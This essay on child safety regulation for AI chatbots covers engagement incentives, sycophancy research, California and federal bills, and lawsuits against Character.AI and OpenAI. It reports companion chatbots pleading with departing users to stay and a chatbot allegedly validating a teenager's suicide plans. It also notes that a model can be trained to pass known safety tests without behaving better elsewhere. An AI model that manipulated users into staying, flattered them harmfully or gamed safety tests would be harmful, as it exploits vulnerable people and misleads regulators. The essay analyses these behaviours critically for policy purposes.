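Suppose, again with invented numbers, that users stay for ten months on average and that a break reminder cuts their time in the app by 20% without making them leave any sooner. A subscriber who pays $10 a month is worth $100 with or without the reminder, and shorter chats reduce the company's computing costs. If advertising income is proportional to time spent, a user who normally brings in $6 a month from advertisements is worth $60 without the reminder and $48 with it.

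Revenue from in-app purchases can be the most sensitive to safer design, because a few users may do most of the buying. If five users in every hundred spend $100 a month and the rest spend $2, the five provide $500 of the $690 total. If a safer design leads two of the five to stop spending, revenue falls by 29%, and those two may be the people the design was meant to protect.

Charging for subscriptions doesn't automatically make a product safe, since a company can still profit from a subscriber who can't bear to cancel. In De Freitas and colleagues' audit of six apps, two of the three with advertisements had the highest rates of manipulative replies to users saying goodbye, and the third had the lowest rate of the five commercial apps. Six apps are too few to show whether advertising affects the rate.

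Advertising has been spreading to general assistants. OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in early 2026, for American adults on its free and cheapest paid plans, while Anthropic said its chatbot, Claude, would carry none. In December 2025, Meta began using what people tell Meta AI to choose the advertisements they see on its platforms, which gives it a reason to want revealing conversations as well as long ones.

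### Why people come back

Retention is usually a better measure of a product's usefulness than minutes of use, because people don't keep returning for months to something useless. But they may also return to something they no longer enjoy. Psychologists distinguish liking an experience from wanting more of it, and people can want more of an experience without liking it, as happens in gambling.

In a four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues, people at the first session rated relationship-seeking models 11 points more engaging, on a 100-point scale, than relationship-avoiding models. By the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to four points. Helpfulness ratings hardly differed at any stage. Meanwhile, people grew more attached but felt less understood.

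A company that ran a one-day A/B test would therefore overestimate how much users value a clingy character. If it measured enjoyment over a month instead, the clingy character's advantage over the safer version would look much smaller. Measuring retention over a month might not reduce that advantage, because attached users could keep coming back even if they enjoyed it little.

A company can't tell satisfaction from dependence without asking its users. Suppose two apps each keep 40% of their users after a month. Of the users who stay, 5% on the first app and 35% on the second say they are trying to cut down. The second app has a problem that the company can't detect from retention alone, and a rise in retention could make it worse.

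### What companies say they want

OpenAI calls its aim "healthy engagement". Its spokesperson, Hannah Wong, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the company looks at return visits as a sign that ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to. Users can also return for other reasons. The Decoder describes a leaked strategy paper from January 2025 that presented ChatGPT as competing with human interaction.

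Anthropic's constitution, its published account of how Claude should behave, says that Claude should be engaging only in the way that a trusted person who cares about us is engaging. Microsoft said in October 2025 that it wasn't chasing engagement or screen time with its assistant, Copilot. Meta's researchers, by contrast, have written that they chose a training signal partly because it correlated with retention. Character.AI's safety manager, in the discussion with k-ID, treated higher engagement as a benefit of good design.

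Outsiders can count how often a chatbot pleads, but they can't see which measure a company used to choose between two versions, or what targets its managers had to meet. Hill and Valentino-DeVries learned of OpenAI's 5% goal from employees. Their investigation drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former staff.

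## What the law should require

Outsiders learned of OpenAI's growth target only because employees talked to reporters. A law could make companies disclose such targets, forbid some of the designs that serve them, or leave design alone and make companies pay damages when a child is hurt. American legislators have been trying some of each. They had introduced nearly 100 state bills on chatbots by August 2026, according to *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026), a report for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank.

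### A duty of care over design

A duty of care is a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm. *It's Time for Accountability* (2026), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, asks Congress to impose one on companies that develop or deploy chatbots. The duty would cover design as well as operation, and companies would have to test whether their products are safe for minors and publish the results.

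A general duty of care is attractive because nobody has to list the dangers in advance. It would cover a new way of making a teenager feel guilty about leaving if a careful company would have seen it coming, even if the only specific rule were a ban on jealous characters. The group also distrusts voluntary promises, saying companies have followed only half of the general safety commitments they made to the White House in 2023.

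In *Why Congress Must Codify a Chatbot Duty of Care*, also from Americans for Responsible Innovation, Nonnecke (2026) adds that courts act only after someone has been hurt, whereas American car and toy safety laws impose duties beforehand. She doubts that a duty of care would crush small firms, because courts ask what a reasonable person would have done in the same situation and would probably expect less of a startup. That lower standard is less reassuring for parents, since a small companion app can be as risky as a large one.

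Ambrose objects that "harm" is too vague to base a legal duty on. Companies afraid of lawsuits might keep teenagers away from useful information about suicide, eating disorders or sexuality. OpenAI's August 2026 update, which did worse on self-harm in simulations but not in trials with real users, shows how hard it can be to tell whether a product is harmful. A court applying a duty of care would have to decide whether releasing the update was reasonable, and companies might wait years for the answer. Legislators could reduce the uncertainty by naming the harms the duty covers and the tests that count as evidence of care. The Future of Life Institute's model bill, the *Safe AI for Kids Act* (2026), partly does this by combining a duty of care with independent testing before release.

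### Targeted safeguards and parental controls

Ambrose wants Congress to require a "child flag" in phones and computers. A parent would set it once, and apps with age-restricted material would have to check for it, so adults wouldn't need to prove their age. She also supports crisis referrals for suicidal children, disclosure of paid content, better parental controls and more research. She opposes mandatory age checks, government time limits, bans on minors and rules against sycophancy.

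Ambrose's best argument is that children's circumstances differ too much for one rule to suit them all. Shortages of mental health professionals affect more than 122 million Americans, and a chatbot is available at night when nobody else is. Some teenagers ask it about their sexuality or health because asking at home feels unsafe. For that reason, she also opposes requiring companies to keep logs of children's conversations for parents to read.

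Her approach works less well for a child whose parents are absent, uninformed or part of the problem. If nobody sets the flag, the child gets the adult product. Most of her proposals also would not change what a company rewards when it trains a chatbot.

Ambrose defends sycophancy partly by citing Cheng and colleagues' finding that people prefer it. But Cheng and colleagues also found that sycophantic replies made people less willing to apologise, so the preference is poor evidence of a benefit. Ambrose thinks the term "sycophancy" is too vague to legislate on, yet she suggests that platforms let parents restrict sycophantic language. A company that built such a setting would have to define the term well enough for the setting to work.

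### Keeping minors out until safety is shown

Common Sense Media wants everyone under 18 kept off companion chatbots, and teenagers kept off ChatGPT until independent tests show that its protections work. The GUARD Act, a federal bill that Senator Josh Hawley introduced in October 2025, would enact the restriction on companion chatbots by requiring their makers to verify users' ages and turn minors away.

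In *From Bans to Recalls*, a Brookings Institution policy brief, Bernstein (2026) makes the fullest argument for keeping children away from simulated relationships. She describes three layers of harm: missing guardrails, designs that create dependence, and the loss of practice at getting along with other people. Most existing laws address only the first, while this approach addresses all three.

Bernstein argues that such a ban amounts to the recall of a faulty car, because the company can bring its product back once it has shown that the product is safe. Most recalls are voluntary, since the government's power to order one is usually enough to make companies careful. A recall also binds every competitor, so a company that gives up its clingy character no longer has to worry about losing users to a rival that keeps one.

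Bernstein wants new companions to need approval before launch, as medicines do. A company would have to show that its chatbot stays within guardrails, doesn't foster excessive use and doesn't displace human relationships. An earlier Brookings article, *Why AI companions need public health regulation, not tech oversight* (2025), says that drugs take about nine years to reach the market under the American system and medical devices about seven. Chatbot makers replace their models several times a year, so regulators would need a much faster process and a rule about which updates count as a new product.

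They would also need evidence that doesn't exist yet. The trials of relationship-seeking chatbots lasted weeks and recruited adults, so no company could currently show that its companion doesn't harm a teenager's friendships. Until someone runs longer studies, a strict burden of proof would amount to an indefinite ban. Many supporters would accept that, but Bernstein herself cites a study in which 3% of participants said that Replika had halted their suicidal thoughts. Although these were self-reports, they suggest that some people would lose something important.

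A ban on companion apps also does not protect a child who confides in a general assistant. The Fulcrum published a proposal to give under-18s a "non-personified default" on all chatbots, a version that nobody would mistake for a person. This proposal is among the closest to safety by design of those for minors, but a company would still have to know which users are under 18 unless it gave everyone the same default.

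### Changing what pays

In *Kids’ AI Chatbot Legislation Must Treat Both the Causes and Symptoms* (Fair Observer, 2026), Jeff Weiner, who works with young people, calls products that are safe by design the "north star." But he thinks detailed design rules will take too long, and that banning harmful outputs one at a time will never catch up. He would first change companies' financial incentives by restricting what they can do with children's data and imposing large penalties when a child is hurt.

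He models the penalties on California's AB 2, a social media bill. A platform that breaks existing law by negligently injuring a child would owe $5,000 per violation, up to $1 million per child, or three times the child's actual damages, whichever is larger. Such penalties are meant to make the expected losses from a harmful feature larger than the income it brings in. The company, which knows its product best, can then choose the cheapest change that works.

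Penalties deter only companies that expect to be able to pay them. Character.AI has already filed for bankruptcy, and many companies that make companion apps are far smaller. A family that sues also has to prove that the chatbot caused the injury, which is hardest when the harm builds up slowly.

Privacy rules reduce what a company can earn from advertising to a child, but an app funded by subscriptions would still profit from the child's attachment. Weiner supports the Youth AI Privacy Act, a Senate bill that would also limit a chatbot's memory to recent data and forbid features that encourage more use. As with Gemini for children, a limited memory could exclude an earlier remark about self-harm. The bill lets companies use what a child types to address a safety issue, which might solve this problem if they are allowed to keep it long enough.

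### California's rules, clause by clause

California has gone further than most states, and its laws mix several of these approaches. SB 243, signed in October 2025, applies to companion chatbots and lets people sue if a violation injures them. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026) summarises the main duties under SB 243, and the California Legislature's *Companion Chatbots* gives the full text.

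Its successor, SB 1119, is named Adam's Law after Adam Raine, a Californian teenager whose parents are suing OpenAI over his suicide. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 10 September 2026 with 12 other bills on children's online safety, including AB 1709 on social media, according to CalMatters' *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (2026).

| Requirement | Law | Kind of rule | Status in December 2026 |
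|---|---|---|---|
| Protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts | SB 243 | Guardrail | In force |
| Break reminders for minors every three hours | SB 243 | Guardrail | In force; SB 1119 replaces the rules for known minors |
| Annual report on crisis referrals | SB 243 | Disclosure | Starts July 2027 |
| Time limits for minors, alerts to parents about self-harm | SB 1119 | Guardrail | Starts July 2027 |
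| Assessment of risks to minors before release | SB 1119 | Design process | Starts July 2027 |
| Independent child safety audits | SB 1119 | Design process | Starts July 2027 |
| No "addictive" features for under-16s, or no under-16s | AB 1709 | Design change or ban | Signed |

The risk assessment comes closest to safety by design, because it covers a chatbot's design and configuration and the company must complete it before releasing a new or substantially changed version. But a company can assess a risk and then respond by adding a filter. According to the legislature's summaries, which CalMatters (2026) reproduces, an earlier draft went further and required companies to ensure that a chatbot posed no "unreasonable risk" of the listed harms to a minor. The summary of the final law leaves that duty out.

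OpenAI supported SB 1119, saying that it "pairs strong protections with continued access to useful AI tools". The company already alerts parents and lets them limit hours, so complying with some of the law will cost it little. The audits and the right of harmed children to sue may cost it more.

Governor Newsom vetoed the most ambitious rule on design, California Legislature's *AB 1064 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025). The bill would have kept companion chatbots from children if the chatbots were foreseeably capable of certain behaviours, such as encouraging self-harm or engaging in sexually explicit interactions. This is nearly the switch-off test, since it depends on what the chatbot can do. The test has limits as law because someone can coax almost any capable language model into a harmful reply, so the bill might have excluded nearly every companion chatbot from the market for children.

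### Other states, Congress and other countries

Most other states have started with guardrails. Ambrose lists eight, including New York, Oregon and Georgia, whose approach to crisis referrals is like California's. A few have begun to regulate design. Bernstein reports that a Washington law of March 2026 prohibits manipulative engagement features, and Ambrose says Colorado's HB 1263 prohibits rewards given at unpredictable intervals to encourage engagement.

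Tech Times' *New York Bans AI Companion Chatbots for Kids* (2026) reports that in June New York's legislature gave final passage to S 9051, which bars companies from offering companion chatbots to minors and sets fines of up to $25,000 per violation. In August, Ambrose still described the bill as proposed. The bill defines the banned products by their "unsafe features", one of which is output that prioritises flattery.

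How much a law achieves depends on definitions like this one. A law that defines "companion" as only an app sold as a friend misses most of the teenagers who talk to chatbots about their feelings, while one that includes anything able to hold a friendly conversation also covers a shop's customer service bot. Ambrose wants clear exemptions to avoid covering such products, but companies have their own reasons to want exemptions. McQue (2026), in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws*, reports that technology companies have been trying to write state rules that exempt some of their key products.

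In Congress, bills represent every one of the policy views.

| Bill | What it would do | View it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Kids Online Safety Act, Senate version | Make platforms prevent and mitigate harms to minors | Duty of care |
| CHATBOT Act | Create family accounts for under-13s, with limits on time and memory | Parental controls |
| CHAT Act 2.0 | Rely on self-reported age, with protective settings for minors | Targeted safeguards |
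| GUARD Act | Verify ages and bar minors from companions | Ban |
| Youth AI Privacy Act | Forbid advertising to minors and training on their data | Changed incentives |
| AI LEAD Act | Apply product liability to AI chatbots | Changed incentives |

The GUARD Act passed its Senate committee unanimously in April 2026. The House approved a broader package in June, but PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children’s Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026) reported that differences with the Senate left the package's future unclear. In August, a Senate committee advanced four bills of its own, and Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* reported that several senators had called the House package "toothless". At the end of November, there was still no federal law specifically requiring chatbot companies to test for harm to children, according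 to Americans for Responsible Innovation.

Other governments have used different tools. Britain's Age Appropriate Design Code works through data protection law and covers default settings at length. The Washington Stand reports that European Union guidelines under the Digital Services Act recommend private accounts for children and turning off autoplay and push notifications. Australia's eSafety Commissioner has formally questioned companion services, and China's rules have forced large companies to withdraw their companion apps.

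### How lawsuits turn design into a legal question

Public Knowledge's *Kids & Teens Safety Regulations for AI Chatbots Could Backfire* sets out the usual legal theories for a family suing a chatbot's maker. The company may have failed to warn users of a danger, been negligent in releasing a product without adequate testing and guardrails, or deceived people about how safe it was. Pennsylvania's May 2026 suit against Character.AI is a deception case, alleging that the platform falsely labelled a chatbot as a licensed mental health professional.

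A warning label may not be enough to defeat a claim of defective design. In many American states, the family has to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger. A competitor's chatbot can supply that evidence. Companies whose companion apps plead with users to stay would have trouble arguing that pleading is unavoidable when Flourish, a rival app, never did it in 200 recorded goodbyes.

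In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, Sewell Setzer's mother alleges that the design of Character.AI contributed to his death. The company argued that its characters' words were protected speech, comparing them to video game dialogue. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway of the federal district court in central Florida declined to accept this argument because she found that the company had not explained why a language model's output should count as speech. She allowed product liability claims about defects in the app to go forward, but not claims about the ideas its characters expressed.

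That was a preliminary ruling, in which a judge assumes that the family's allegations are true. NewsRadio WFLA's *Character.AI Files For Bankruptcy, Disney To Buy Assets For $20 Million* (2026) says the company and the family later settled through mediation. The settlement spared a grieving family a trial, but it also meant no jury decided whether the design was defective.

Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI in a San Francisco court in August 2025, alleging that ChatGPT validated their son's plans to kill himself. The Argument's *We need to be able to sue AI companies* quotes the parents' claim that OpenAI owed users like Adam a duty "to exercise reasonable care in designing their product", and adds that it remains to be seen whether courts will agree. A California State Senate press release says that Adam died "after coaching by ChatGPT", which is the family's central allegation, not a court's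 finding.

Plaintiffs have got further against social media companies. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury held Meta and Google, which owns YouTube, liable for addicting a teenage girl and harming her mental health, and awarded $6 million. The same month, Meta was found liable at a trial in New Mexico for steering children towards sexual material and predators, with $375 million in penalties. In August the judge there declared Meta a public nuisance, added $567 million and ordered it to overhaul its safeguards for teenagers. Later that month, a trial began in Oakland in which 29 state attorneys general accuse Meta of addicting children and misusing their data.

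These cases suggest that jurors will fault a company for the design of its feed. But they don't settle the science. A verdict about one girl can't show what happens to teenagers in general, and Ambrose argues that "addiction" isn't an accurate term for chatbot use. The New Mexico order also matters because it requires the company to change its safeguards, whereas damages alone would let it keep a harmful design and pay for it. But a judge who orders such changes takes on a regulator's job and must later decide whether the company has done enough.

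### When a design rule restricts speech

Opponents of these laws often argue that regulating a chatbot's design regulates speech, which the First Amendment to the US Constitution protects. This argument is stronger against some rules than others.

Autoplay is the easiest case because a rule that turns it off applies equally to an algebra lecture and a video about fasting, and a teenager can still watch either by pressing play. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, nonetheless opposed AB 1709, the California law covering autoplay and infinite scroll. It argued that the law defines addictive features so broadly that it would shut under-16s out of social media altogether. If so, the loss of speech would come from excluding teenagers, since turning off autoplay takes very little from them.

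By contrast, a law forbidding chatbots to discuss suicide with minors would regulate speech based on its content. Ambrose thinks that letting governments decide which content is harmful to children would probably violate the First Amendment. The safety case for such a ban is also weak. A child in danger needs a reply that leads to help, and the ban would also stop a chatbot from telling a fifteen-year-old how to help a suicidal friend.

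A persona that claims to love the user is much harder to classify. "I love you, please don't go" is a sentence, and a rule against it depends on its meaning, but it is also a way to keep someone in an app, like autoplay. Conway's ruling favours treating it as a design feature, but the ruling came from one trial judge at an early stage of the case and doesn't bind other courts. Adult users may also have a right to hear "I love you" from software, even if the company has no right to make its software produce those words.

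Legislators could reduce the risk by regulating the company's conduct. For example, they might bar it from rewarding a chatbot in training for prolonging a conversation after the user has said goodbye. Such a rule would not refer to any idea or subject, though it would change what the chatbot says. A company could still argue that the rule's purpose was to suppress certain messages, and courts have not settled how they would treat such a rule.

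Rules that protect only minors raise a separate speech problem, because they give companies a reason to check everyone's age, and adults who won't identify themselves may lose access. Reason Foundation's *The Senate’s CHATBOT Act could undermine privacy and free speech* makes this objection to the CHATBOT Act's verification requirements, and EFF makes a similar one to the Youth AI Privacy Act. Applying a design rule to all users would remove the need for age checks, but it would also restrict adults who want a companion that acts jealous and understand what it is. A rule against chatbots pleading with users who are trying to leave seems easier to justify for everyone than a rule against romance.

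Keeping records also creates privacy risks. The CHATBOT Act would have companies store teenagers' conversations so that parents can review them, and EFF warns that hackers and people suing the family would also want those records. Character.AI's plan to auction old chats from minors' accounts suggests that this worry is plausible.

### What an inspector can check

A law has little effect if nobody can tell whether a company has obeyed it. Legislators can require specific safeguards, a design process, or an outcome.

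Safeguards listed in a law are the easiest to inspect. An inspector can open an account, chat for three hours and see whether a break reminder appears. This test can catch a missing reminder or one that often fails, as ChatGPT's did in the Youth AI Safety Institute's tests, but it can't show whether any teenager takes a break. A company can also provide every listed safeguard while training its chatbot to be as hard to leave as possible.

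A process rule lets an inspector look inside the company. Under SB 1119, an auditor must report whether the company has established and followed policies to comply with the law, and the lead auditor certifies the results under penalty of perjury. But a company could faithfully follow a weak policy. The audit would be much more useful if auditors examined what the company rewards in training and which metrics it uses to decide A/B tests. They could then see, for example, whether managers had rejected a version that encouraged lonely users to turn to their friends because that version reduced return visits.

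Parents won't see these reports. California's attorney general may request one for cause, and it then stays confidential. Earlier drafts would have sent every report to the attorney general and required a public summary each year from 2028. Confidentiality makes companies more willing to be frank with auditors, but it keeps parents and schools from using the reports to compare products.

Outcome rules are based on what a product does. The Reason Foundation prefers them to design mandates and fears that the CHATBOT Act would replace outcome rules with such mandates. Some outcomes are easy to test from outside. For example, De Freitas and colleagues measured, without the companies' help, how often companion apps manipulated departing users. A law could set a maximum rate and let each company decide whether to meet it with a filter, a new persona or different training.

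Crisis referrals could work the same way. Suppose a law required a referral in at least 95% of replies to prompts that clinicians agree need one. On 200 such prompts, a product that exactly met the standard would miss about 10, and rarely more than 16. In the Youth AI Safety Institute's tests, ChatGPT missed about 52 of 201, so an inspector could have confidently concluded that it fell short. The inspector would have to keep changing the prompts, because a company can train a model to pass a known test without making it behave better elsewhere.

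Rare failures are much harder to measure. If an inspector runs 3,000 test conversations and sees no disaster, the usual statistical rule of thumb puts the true rate below about one in 1,000. A service that handles a million such conversations a week could still have up to about 1,000 disasters a week. Only the company has enough conversations to measure a rate that low, so regulators would need its data.

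Company data can mislead unless the law requires the right figures. SB 243 will require operators to report how many crisis referrals they issued. As with OpenAI's claim about hotline displays, a higher count wouldn't show that a chatbot had become better at spotting distress. It would be more useful for operators to have clinicians judge which conversations in a random sample called for a referral, and to report the share of those that got one. EPIC (2026), a privacy group, supports a model bill that would make companies publish key safety metrics for their chatbots, and defining those metrics this precisely would make them comparable.

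The outcomes that matter most, such as whether teenagers keep their friends and sleep enough, are the hardest to enforce. An inspector can't tell from a chat log why a girl stopped seeing her friends, and a company can't control everything else in her life. Regulators could require large companies to randomly vary features that they already consider safe, such as how a chatbot ends a conversation, and to let independent researchers survey users who agree to take part. The Virginia Division of Legislative Services concluded that a lack of public data had delayed action on chatbots, and that legislators should prevent harm and collect the missing data at the same time.
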